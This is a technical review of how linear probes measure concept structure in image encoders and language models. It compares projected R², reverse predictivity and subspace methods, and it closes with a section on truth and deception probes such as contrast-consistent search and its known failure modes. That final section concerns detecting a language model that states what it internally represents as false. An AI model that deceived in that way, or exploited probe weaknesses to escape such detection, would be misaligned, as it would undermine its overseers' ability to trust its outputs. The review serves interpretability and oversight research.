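The last score is a little above 0.5, presumably because averages over a limited number of points also fit some noise by chance. This hardly matters in the real datasets. Even in PUG-Animal, which has the most factors to fit for its size, the sums would explain only about 0.3% of pure noise.

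When the whitened score is 0.5, the additive share of the embedding's variance could therefore be far more than half, because whitening magnifies even directions with hardly any variance. In the vision model OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, for example, one direction captures at least 95% of the variation among the six factors for size on dSprites. The size probe's six weight vectors also span other directions, which may contain little except noise, but after whitening each counts as much as the main one. Reporting projected R² both with and without whitening would show whether a low score comes from such directions.

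### What current image encoders score

The study covers DINO models as well as CLIP and SigLIP models, which both learned to match pictures with captions. Besides dSprites, Uselis and colleagues used PUG-Animal and MPI3D. PUG-Animal has computer-generated scenes of 68 characters, in three sizes and three textures, in front of 64 backgrounds. MPI3D has photographs of objects on a robotic arm.

Projected R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for the pretrained encoders and 0.12 to 0.42 for a random encoder. The ranges overlap slightly because scores vary by dataset, but every pretrained encoder scored higher than the random one on each dataset, so pretraining adds linear structure. The random encoder's scores are too high to be due to chance, so some of the structure must come from the images and the architecture.

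On all three datasets, encoders with a higher projected R² also generalized better to new combinations of concepts. Uselis and colleagues measured this by training one linear classifier per concept on 10% of the combinations and averaging the classifiers' accuracy on combinations left out of training. The relationship held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D once accuracy was close to its maximum.

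They also measured the angles between concepts in the original, unprojected embeddings. The average absolute cosine between factors of different concepts, such as "red" and "square", was 0.09 to 0.12 for pretrained encoders and 0.32 for the random one. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The pretrained encoders' concepts are close to perpendicular but overlap more than they would by chance. The average within a concept was 0.53 to 0.55, which is unsurprising for concepts like size and position, whose values tend to lie along a line.

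The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-AO, where the text encoder supplied the probes. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the average was 0.07 between nouns and adjectives, 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives.

### Why generalization would require this structure

Uselis and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, linear classifiers can generalize to new combinations of concepts only if the encoder represents each input as a sum of concept vectors, with the vectors for different concepts at right angles. This gives them a theoretical reason to look for both properties.

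The theorem covers k concepts with two values each and one embedding per combination. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each concept, using the logistic loss, on some of the combinations. The training set can be any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. Alternatively, it can be one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With size and colour, both rules allow any three of the four kinds of shape. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

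- **Divisibility:** the classifiers leave some region of the embedding space for every combination.
- **Transferability:** after training on any allowed set, they classify every combination correctly.
- **Stability:** whichever allowed set they trained on, they give every input the same probabilities.

Every embedding is therefore an exact sum of one vector per concept value, and changing one concept moves the embedding at right angles to the movement from changing any other concept.

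The proof relies on gradient descent approaching the max-margin classifier when the classes are separable. Suppose the training set contains a large red shape, a small red one and a small blue one. The large red shape is the only large one, so it must lie on the margin, where its score is exactly +1. Every kind of shape is the only one of its size in some allowed set. By stability, all these sets produce the same classifier, so every large shape scores +1 and every small one −1, whatever its colour.

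A max-margin classifier's weight vector is parallel to the shortest line between the two classes. The proof shows that, for both red and blue shapes, this line joins two shapes that differ only in size. The step from small to large is therefore the same for both colours, so the embedding is the sum of a size part and a colour part. Recolouring a shape doesn't change its size score, so the colour step is perpendicular to the size classifier's weights and therefore to the size step.

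For concepts with two values, the converse also holds, so exact sums with perpendicular steps are enough for this kind of generalization. But real probes change a little with every retraining, and Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization. Their datasets also include concepts with up to 68 values. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates only how far an encoder is from the ideal, and neither confirms nor refutes the theorem.

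Perfect linear classification doesn't require factorization, because each embedding only has to be on the correct side of a boundary. Suppose the four kinds of shape have the two-number embeddings (±1, ±1), except that large red moves from (1, 1) to (5, 1). Probes that each use one axis still classify every shape correctly. But the step from small to large is now 6 for red shapes and 2 for blue ones, and projected R² falls to 0.9. Uselis and colleagues construct cases with perfect classification and projected R² as low as 0.32.

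In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues found the same gap in networks trained from scratch. They varied the share of concept combinations in the network's training data, then trained probes on all the combinations. The probes reached 100% accuracy once the network's training data included roughly a quarter of the combinations, but R² exceeded 0.8 only when it included at least three quarters.

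### Interactions that the projection removes

Projection can also remove the very thing that makes an encoder non-additive. Suppose the third number in the embedding is 2ab instead of brightness:

| Shape | a | b | Embedding (a, b, 2ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 2) |
| Large blue | +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −2) |
| Small red | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −2) |
| Small blue | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 2) |

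The third number is an interaction, meaning that the effect of size on it depends on colour. It has a variance of 4, and no sum of a size vector and a colour vector can explain any of it, so raw R² is 2/6 = 0.33. Probes trained on all four shapes put their weights on the first two numbers, because the third doesn't correlate with either concept. After projection, only (a, b) remains and R² is 1.

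The encoder is nevertheless far from linear. Changing the size from small to large moves a red shape by (2, 0, 4) and a blue one by (2, 0, −4). The cosine between these steps is −0.6, so they point in largely opposite directions. The angles between the factors don't reflect this either, because averaging over colour cancels the third number, leaving factors of (±1, 0, 0) for size and (0, ±1, 0) for colour, which are perpendicular.

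It also fails the generalization test. A max-margin probe for size trained on every shape except small blue gets the weights (2, −1.6, 0.8), up to scale, and classifies small blue as large. The theorem is about the whole embedding, so a projected R² of 1 doesn't establish the structure the theorem requires.

Another result from Uselis and colleagues helps explain this. If every probe gives one fixed score when its concept value is present and another when it is absent, then some set of exactly additive embeddings produces the same scores. The real embeddings are therefore additive within the span of the probes, though they may not be outside it.

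This matters for the published scores because each of the three main datasets has exactly one picture per combination. PUG-Animal, for instance, has 64 × 68 × 3 × 3 = 39,168 pictures. Apart from small differences between photographs in MPI3D, no unlabelled property varies independently of the concepts. In dSprites and PUG-Animal, all the non-additive variance that the projection removes is therefore interaction between the labelled concepts, although its stated purpose is to discard information about anything other than those concepts.

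The variance left unexplained after projection is also ambiguous. Uselis and colleagues found that it was spread over many directions, with none dominant, and concluded that it was unstructured. But interactions among six or seven concepts could also spread over many directions. When a program draws each combination exactly once, any departure from the sums is an interaction by definition.

A better way to separate nuisances from interactions is to use several pictures of each combination, with the nuisance varied at random. The researcher then averages the embeddings within each combination and computes R² on these averages, without projection. With m pictures per combination, the nuisance variance in the brightness example falls from 8 to 8/m, so the score approaches 1 as m grows, while the score for (a, b, 2ab) stays at 0.33. The 2025 experiments had a suitable dataset, with 100 samples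 per combination. Kutluozen and colleagues instead measure reverse predictivity, the share of the embedding's total variance that the concepts predict linearly.

Predicting embeddings for new combinations is another test that doesn't need a projection. If the encoder is additive, then

z(small blue) = z(small red) + z(large blue) − z(large red).

For (a, b, 2ab), this predicts (−1, −1, −6) instead of (−1, −1, 2), which reveals the interaction. Uselis and colleagues prove a general version for two concepts with n values each. If the embeddings are exact sums and their factors span 2n − 1 dimensions, two combinations per concept value are enough to learn a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly.

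They applied this to pretrained encoders by recovering the factors from two combinations per value, then using them to classify unseen combinations. On every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one concept. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, sizes and orientations, but no encoder was perfect. Results for individual concepts are more informative than one R² for the whole embedding because they show where the sums fail.

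### How the score depends on the probes

Projected R² depends on the embeddings only through the probes' scores. Two embeddings that get the same score from every probe have the same projection, and whitening removes the effect of how the weights are scaled. Computing R² from the whitened probe scores would therefore give the same result.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the probe-invisible subspace as the directions that don't affect any probe's output, and the probe-visible quotient as what remains of the embedding when those directions are ignored. Lee and Kondor use the quotient to transfer probes between models, since only the visible parts of the two models' embeddings need to match. For (a, b, 2ab), the third axis is invisible to the size and colour probes. Adding a probe for whether size and colour "match" (large red or small blue) would make that axis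 visible and lower projected R² from 1 to 0.67.

If a probe is contaminated by a nuisance feature, the span of the probes includes some of that feature's variance. In the brightness example, suppose the size probe weights brightness a quarter as much as size. Size then contributes 1 to the variance of the probe's score and brightness contributes 0.5, so the sums explain two thirds of the variance in this direction and all of it in the colour direction. Projected R² falls from 1 to 0.83, even though the encoder is the same.

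Redundant probes can distort the measurement even more. Suppose a researcher retrains the size probe with another random seed and adds it to the original two. The new probe has a weight of 0.01 on brightness. The difference between the two size probes points along the brightness axis, so the probes' span now includes that axis. Whitening then gives brightness as much weight as size or colour, and the score falls to 0.67. Removing directions that contribute almost nothing to the probes' weights would prevent this, but the researcher has to choose the cut-off before seeing the scores.

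Projected R² also depends on which combinations the probes trained on. For (a, b, 2ab), it is 1 if they trained on all four shapes, but about 0.52 if small blue was missing, because the probes then put weight on the interaction. Uselis and colleagues report a similar pattern in real encoders. Projected R² rose and levelled off as the probes trained on more combinations, then jumped when they trained on nearly all of them. The ranking of the encoders stayed the same, so comparisons between encoders are more reliable than any single value, provided the probes trained on the same combinations.

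Some of the link between projected R² and accuracy may also arise because both are computed from the same probes. Both measures will be high if each probe's score depends only on its own concept, and both can fall if other concepts affect the scores. Uselis and colleagues found the same relationship when they took the probes from the models' text encoders, using phrases such as "A picture of a small object". This rules out quirks of probe training as the cause, but they still used each set of text probes to compute both measures. A stricter test would define the span with one set of probes and measure accuracy with a separate set trained on different combinations.

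### Other ways to find the subspace

Logistic regression weights are only one way to define a concept's subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) had already divided a language model's embedding space into a concept subspace and everything perpendicular to it, and defined measures of how much information about the concept each part contains. The second part needs checking because a subspace can be enough to decode a concept without containing all the information about it.

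Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five methods:

- Logistic regression uses the probe's weight vectors.
- Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions in which the classes differ most relative to the variation within them.
- The class-mean method uses the span of the average embeddings of the classes.
- The covariance method uses the covariance between the embedding and the labels.
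- LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues developed for erasing concepts, whitens the embeddings before using that covariance.

They estimated subspaces for gender and for 28 professions from BERT embeddings of short biographies, then trained new probes inside and outside each subspace. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | Gender, inside its subspace | Gender, outside it | Profession, inside its subspace | Profession, outside it | Gender, inside the profession subspace |
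|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 86.5 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| Class means | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 99.2 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 99.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 73.4 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 95.4 |

Always guessing the most common class would score 53.5% for gender and 30.0% for profession.

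All five methods found a subspace from which a probe could decode gender almost perfectly. But a new probe still scored 98.7% outside the logistic regression subspace. The embeddings encode gender redundantly, so more than one subspace can serve as the gender subspace, and each can give a different projected R². If an encoder represented a concept additively in some directions and non-additively in others, the score would depend on which directions the probe used.

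The class-mean, covariance and LEACE methods leave much less of the concept behind because removing their subspaces gives all the classes the same average embedding. No linear probe can then beat chance on the data used to find the subspace.

Isolating a concept's subspace doesn't remove other concepts from it. Probes decoded gender with 73% to 99% accuracy inside the profession subspaces, partly because some professions have many more women than men. Accuracy was 95% even in a random subspace of the same size. Researchers who project onto a concept subspace to remove a nuisance variable should therefore check whether a probe can still decode that variable there.

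The choice of method can also change R². In the earlier example from brain recordings, the two channels are s + d and d, where the signal s has variance 1 and the disturbance d has variance 9. Projecting onto the best probe's weights leaves only s, so R² is 1. Projecting onto the difference between the class means, which lies entirely in the first channel, leaves s + d, so R² is 0.1.

LEACE extracts the signal as the probe does but places the result along the difference between the class means, giving (s, 0). R² is again 1, and the result preserves the direction in which the signal moves the embedding, so LEACE is a good alternative to the probe span for studying angles between concepts. Like the other four methods, it would still miss the interaction in (a, b, 2ab), because the third number doesn't correlate with either label.

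LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to new data. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for phones, the individual sounds of speech, in the speech model HuBERT. On recordings of other speakers, a probe still identified the phone 29.6% of the time with that subspace removed, compared with 7.8% for guessing the most common phone.

Concepts with an open-ended set of values are even harder to isolate. A LEACE subspace estimated from 40 speakers gave 48.9% accuracy at telling 40 other speakers apart, compared with 79.9% for the whole embedding. When the subspace was estimated from 1,172 speakers and covered 500 of the 768 dimensions, accuracy rose to 77.4% inside it and was only 6.9% outside it. But a probe inside this larger subspace could also identify about 70% of the phones.

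## Measuring how much of the representation the concepts occupy

Projected R² discards the parts of the embedding that the probes don't use before it measures structure. Kutluozen and colleagues instead keep the whole embedding and measure what share of it the concepts account for, because a wide enough network can make a concept linearly decodable without having learned anything about it.

### Why random features are enough for a probe

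Suppose a set of pictures varies only in the horizontal position p of a shape, and we compute cos(wp + b) for a random frequency w and shift b. This number is a poor guide to position because it rises and falls as the shape moves, so different positions can give the same value. But a weighted sum of hundreds of such numbers, each with its own w and b, can approximate p, p² or almost any other smooth function of p, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a sound.

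The proof that Kutluozen and colleagues give builds on work by Rahimi and Recht from 2007. It writes the concept as a weighted average over every feature the random draw could have produced. A network with d random features contains a sample of them, and the error of a sample average shrinks as the sample grows. To decode k concepts with a mean squared error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

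d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

features. K limits the size of any one feature, and R is larger for concepts that are less smooth functions of the input. For two concepts with K = R = 1, an error of 0.01 and a probability of 95%, the formula gives 4,000 features. That is a cautious bound, and far fewer may do. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, though, and a probe may not find them from a limited number of pictures.

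A high forward R² (the ordinary R² for predicting concepts from embeddings) therefore fits two very different encoders. In one, the concepts organise the embedding:

embedding = Wc + constant + residual,

where c is the list of concept values, W is a matrix, and the residual is uncorrelated with the concepts and has little variance compared with Wc. Kutluozen and colleagues call this a linear world model. In the other, which they call a kernel machine, the embedding is a large collection of functions of the input. A probe can find a combination that gives the concepts, but most of the variance has nothing to do with them.

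### Predicting the embedding from the concepts

One way to tell these apart is to predict in the reverse direction too. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) did this to compare vision networks with macaque brains. The networks predicted about half of the variance in the responses of inferior temporal cortex neurons, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions, so the asymmetry probably reflects a difference between networks and brains.

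Kutluozen and colleagues replace the neurons with concept labels. If e is an embedding and ē the average embedding, then

reverse R² = 1 − Σ‖e − Wc − m‖² / Σ‖e − ē‖²,

where least squares chooses the matrix W and the constant vector m. This is reverse predictivity. An embedding that stores 12 positions exactly in 12 of its 768 numbers, and unrelated values of equal variance in the other 756, has a forward R² of 1 and a reverse R² of 12/768, or 0.016.

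Reverse R² usually can't reach 1, because 12 concept values can account for at most 12 dimensions of the embedding. The most variance that any 12 dimensions can hold is the variance along the 12 largest principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most. This gives a ceiling of

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal components, largest first, and r is the number of dimensions in which the concept values vary. Dividing reverse R² by the ceiling makes encoders with different spectra easier to compare, but the ratio can mislead by itself. In the example with 768 equally variable numbers, the ceiling is also 12/768. The concepts reach 100% of it while accounting for less than 2% of the variance.

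### Where the concepts lie and whether their directions transfer

Spectral concentration measures how well linear functions of the concepts predict the embedding's main directions. The researcher keeps the r largest principal components, whitens them, and computes reverse R². Whitening gives every component equal weight, so the score is the average share of a component's variance that the concepts explain.

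The measures differ on the encoder from the previous section, which stores size, colour and background brightness with variances of 1, 1 and 8. For the two concepts, size and colour, forward R² is 1 and reverse R² is 0.2. The ceiling on reverse R² for any two concepts is (8 + 1)/10 = 0.9, so size and colour reach 22% of it. Spectral concentration is 0.5, because they explain none of the largest component and all of the next. Projected R² is 1.

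The remaining test is whether a probe trained on pictures in one drawing style works on pictures in another style in which the same concepts vary. A probe for position, for example, should still work if the encoder represents position in the same direction in both styles. Kutluozen and colleagues first subtract each style's average embedding, then measure how well the probe's predictions correlate with the true values. Correlation ignores differences in scale.

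For all these measures, low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen concepts, but high scores don't establish one.

### A simulation in which the answer is known

To check the measures, Kutluozen and colleagues drew pairs of numbers at random from a square and computed 256 fixed random cosine functions of each pair. A small neural network received only these 256 values. They compared an untrained network with one trained to recover the original two numbers through a linear readout.

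The untrained network's forward R² was close to 1 once its embeddings had about 100 numbers, as the theory predicts. Its reverse R² levelled off at around 0.2. At a width of 1,024, the trained network had a forward R² of 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Its reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without. A probe could not have distinguished the two trained networks, even though over a fifth of the variance in the one trained without weight decay was unrelated to the task.

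Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay works through the readout. If a number moves the embedding by only 0.01, the readout needs a weight of about 100 to recover it, and weight decay penalizes large weights. The network can reduce this penalty by giving the number a large share of the variance. This is plausible, but they applied weight decay to every weight in the network, so their experiment doesn't rule out that it also worked by shrinking whatever the readout did not need.

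As the networks grew, the other measures became less useful for distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones, and only reverse R² still showed a wide gap. At a width of 1,024, spectral concentration was 0.71 for the untrained network and close to 1 for the trained ones. The untrained network also scored nearly as well as the trained ones when the probe learned from the middle of the square and had to extrapolate to the edges.

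### DINOv3 on drawn scenes

The scenes of four people and two animals described at the start come from SVG-World, which Kutluozen and colleagues built for these tests. It has 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one Western. A dolphin and a turtle in the first become two horses in the second, but the same numbers control the layout. The table gives results for the 12 position values, averaged over the styles:

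| Measure | Pretrained DINOv3 | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², same probe penalty for both | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen for each | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights doubles the random encoder's forward R². The probes are ridge regressions, which minimise the squared error plus a constant α times the sum of the squared weights. The random encoder's embeddings had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained ones. If the variance is 25 times smaller, the probe needs weights five times as large to make the same predictions, so the penalty is 25 times as high. Setting α to 1 for both encoders therefore put the random encoder at a disadvantage. Choosing α by cross-validation,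 which tries several values on held-out parts of the training data, cut the gap in forward R² from 0.55 to 0.25 but hardly changed reverse R².

More than half of DINOv3's apparent advantage in decoding thus came from the probe's penalty setting. Any study that uses a random baseline can make this mistake. When the penalty was chosen properly, an untrained ResNet-50 with 2,048-number embeddings decoded the positions slightly better than the pretrained one (0.95 against 0.93).

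The gap in reverse R² is more robust. All six vision transformers in the study scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher on reverse R² than their random versions. DINOv3's predictable variance also lies in fewer directions. On the underwater scenes, 17 principal components contained 90% of it, compared with 55 to 59 for the random encoders.

However, a random encoder may be too easy a baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues also computed the measures on the raw pictures, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The pixels had a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, about the same as DINOv3, and reached 42% of their ceiling. So DINOv3 keeps position prominent, unlike random layers, but makes it no more prominent than it already was in the pictures.

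Transfer between styles is weaker evidence than Kutluozen and colleagues suggest. With embeddings averaged over each picture's patches, DINOv3's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the random encoder's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. They stress that the gap between the two persisted across styles, but an untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the pretrained one (0.31 against 0.34), and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than its pretrained version (0.46 against 0.27). Correlation is also a lenient measure. Even after they rescaled the DINOv3 probe's output to suit the new style, its R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

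The concepts occupied a smaller share of the embedding in larger encoders. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Ranking the models by probe score would therefore give the reverse of ranking them by how much of the embedding the positions occupy.

### Photographs, and benchmarks where random encoders win

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. On 20,000 of these photographs, pretrained DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and random encoders reached 7% to 11%. These results are close to those on SVG-World, so the pattern isn't limited to drawings.

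It breaks down on simpler pictures. The next table covers dSprites, MPI3D and 3D Shapes, a collection of drawings of single objects. Each cell gives the pretrained encoder's score and then the random encoder's:

| Dataset and encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| dSprites, CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
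| 3D Shapes, DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

On dSprites, the concepts are decoded much less accurately from the random DINOv3, yet they explain 61% of the variance in its representation. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, position, size and colour account for much of the difference between pictures. An encoder whose output stays close to its input can therefore have a high reverse R² without having learned anything. On 3D Shapes, even the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84.

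That can't be the whole explanation for dSprites, where the pixels score only 0.21. The random encoder's variance there lies almost entirely in one or two directions, so the concepts need to explain only those. Kutluozen and colleagues check for this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals n when the variance is spread equally over n directions. It was 1.9 for the random DINOv3 and 4.4 for the pretrained one.

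Reverse R² also depends on how the researcher codes the concepts. Suppose moving a shape from left to centre to right takes the embedding from (−1, 1) to (0, 0) to (1, 1). Position coded as −1, 0 and 1 explains 75% of the variance, because a straight line can't fit the bend. Position coded as three columns, one for each position, explains all of it. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the pretrained encoder's reverse R² was 0.56 below the random encoder's with the main coding, which treats angles as points on a circle and leaves out categories such as shape. With every concept coded as a single number, it was 0.08 above. The sign of the difference also depended on the coding for CLIP on MPI3D. A reverse R² therefore means little unless the study lists its concepts and their coding.

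### The same number under two names

Uselis et al. and Kutluozen et al. draw different lessons, but their basic measures can be identical. Suppose every combination of concept values is equally common, and the researcher uses one-hot coding, in which each concept value (such as "red" or "large") has a column containing 1 if the value applies and 0 if not. Reverse predictivity then regresses the embeddings on these columns.

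In such a balanced grid, colour says nothing about size, so the regression splits into a separate one for each concept. Regressing on the colour columns alone predicts the average red embedding for every red picture and the average blue embedding for every blue one. The full regression therefore predicts

overall mean + (average for this colour − overall mean) + (average for this size − overall mean) + …

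The terms in brackets are the factors that Uselis and colleagues recover by averaging and then add up. Both methods divide the same squared error by the same total variance, so raw factorization R² equals reverse R². Both are 0.2 for the encoder with brightness and 0.33 for the encoder (a, b, 2ab), in which size and colour interact. If the grid has gaps, they are still equal as long as the factors are fitted by least squares. Estimates on held-out pictures will differ slightly.

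The refined measures, projected R² and spectral concentration, are also related. Both whiten a set of directions and average the share that the concepts explain. Projected R² uses the directions that the probes read, while spectral concentration uses those in which the embeddings vary most.

The two groups therefore disagree about how to interpret the variance that the concepts leave unexplained. Uselis and colleagues think much of it reflects other information, which a test of linear structure should set aside, while Kutluozen and colleagues take it as evidence that the concepts do not dominate the representation.

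The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between pretrained and random encoders. On dSprites, Uselis and colleagues found a higher projected R² for every pretrained encoder than for their random one, whereas in the other study the random DINOv3 had a much higher reverse R² than the pretrained one. The studies used different random networks and versions of dSprites, but the difference in measures alone could produce such a conflict. An encoder with one or two dominant directions gets a high reverse R² if the concepts explain those directions. After whitening, those directions count no more than any other direction the probes read.

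### What the remaining variance might be doing

Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose encoders to be linear world models of any short list of concepts, because these encoders have to serve many uses. A reverse R² of 0.18 for 12 positions is not a defect in a model that also has to represent hats, horses and water.

They worry that the structure a probe ignores may determine what happens when the inputs change or familiar concepts appear in new combinations. That structure may also matter when someone moves an embedding along the probe's direction to change a model's behaviour. They predict that directions from encoders with low scores will work on familiar inputs and less well on others, but they haven't tested this.

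The two encoders from the previous section show that we can't judge from the size of the remainder whether it will make a probe fail. The encoder with brightness has the lower reverse R², but brightness is harmless to a probe trained on balanced data. The interaction 2ab in the other encoder makes a probe fail on an unseen combination.

Using several pictures of each combination, as described earlier, separates interactions from other information. An encoder with all four numbers (a, b, 2ab and brightness) has a total variance of 14, of which 14% is additive, 29% is interaction and 57% is other information. A large interaction share is a concern for new combinations of the labelled concepts, while a large share of other information is more of a concern when the background or style changes.

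A concept that explains little of the variance can still be important to the model. In *Representation biases* (2025), a small network learned to report an easy feature of its input and a hard one. The output depended equally on both, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that analyses based on variance may neglect features that are important to a model's computations.

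Some evidence suggests that the unexplained part matters less for predicting human behaviour. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the parts of vision networks that align with macaque brain activity also predict human behaviour better. However, this finding is about how well networks model people, and it provides little evidence about which parts the networks themselves rely on.

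### When a linear representation defeats a linear probe

Random features produce false positives, in which a probe succeeds although the concepts don't organise the embedding. False negatives can occur when an encoder represents more concepts than its embedding has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works because only a few of the concepts are present in any one input.

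Suppose each picture contains exactly one of three objects, and the embedding is (1, 0) for a cat, (1, 1) for a dog and (1, −1) for a horse. Each embedding is an exact sum of one vector per concept, so reverse R² is 1. But the cat's embedding lies halfway between the other two, so any linear score gives the cat the average of the dog's and horse's scores. No yes-or-no linear probe can therefore put the cat above a cut-off and both of the others below it. If the three are equally common, the forward R² for "cat" is 0. A nonlinear rule, such as checking whether the second number is near zero, identifies the cat every time.

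*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions different methods need to recover n concepts when k are present at once. Nonlinear methods need on the order of k ln(n/k) dimensions, and linear methods need on the order of (k²/ln k) × ln(n/k). For a million concepts with 100 present, that is about 920 dimensions for nonlinear methods and 20,000 for linear ones. A typical language model's embedding has 4,096. These figures are calculated with the formulas' unknown constants set to 1, so they indicate the scale of the gap rather than exact thresholds.

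Among nonlinear methods, they favour sparse coding. It starts from a dictionary with one vector per concept and runs a separate search for each embedding to find a small set of these vectors that adds up to that embedding. They tested it on artificial embeddings, holding out some combinations of concepts from training. For example, concept 1 might appear with concept 2 in training but only with concept 3 in the test, so a probe that had learned to rely on concept 2 would fail.

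With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations, for anything from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the embeddings contained the information even where linear probes missed it. In practice, the researcher has to learn the dictionary from the embeddings. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more concepts, the learned dictionaries were poor and the linear probe did better. Sparse autoencoders, which train a network to find the sparse code in a single pass, had no consistent advantage over probing the embeddings directly.

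A failed linear probe is thus weak evidence that a concept is absent, and a nonlinear probe or a sparse code is worth trying. But recovering a concept with a long iterative search doesn't show that the model can use it. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity to recover their features, which is much less computation than such a search can use. The next layer of a language model may be similarly limited.

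It is also unclear how often superposition makes probes fail on real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared sparse coding with linear probes on eight text-classification tasks using the language model Gemma-2-2B. Sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy and linear probes averaged 95.6%. But those tasks don't hold out combinations of concepts, which is the test that exposed the failure on artificial data. No public benchmark for natural text holds out such combinations.

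## Auditing probes for truth and deception in language models

Truth is harder to isolate than size or colour. True statements tend to be more widely believed than false ones, easier to look up and more probable as text, and a probe trained to separate the two can use any of these properties. Mistaking one of these properties for truth also matters more than a similar mistake about size or colour, because researchers want to use such probes to detect when a language model outputs something that it internally represents as false.

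### Looking for truth without labels

An ordinary truth probe needs labelled statements, so people can train one only on questions they can answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question:

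1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻).
2. Run both versions through the language model and record the embedding of the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" embedding from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" embedding from all the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe, with an output p between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

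loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared difference is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25.

The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

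Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When prompts to one of the models, UnifiedQA, began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to recover knowledge that the model's outputs don't reflect.

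### Other features that satisfy the loss

The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent across a question's two answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve this consistency with any yes-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for a random half of the questions and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version has zero loss, even though its answer to each question is just the random value h.

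Their other theorem starts from any probe. Replacing the probe's output p with 1 − p for both versions of a question reverses its answer to that question but leaves the loss unchanged, provided the loss treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, as their corrected version does. This works for any selection of questions, so for every possible set of answers there is a probe with the same loss as the original.

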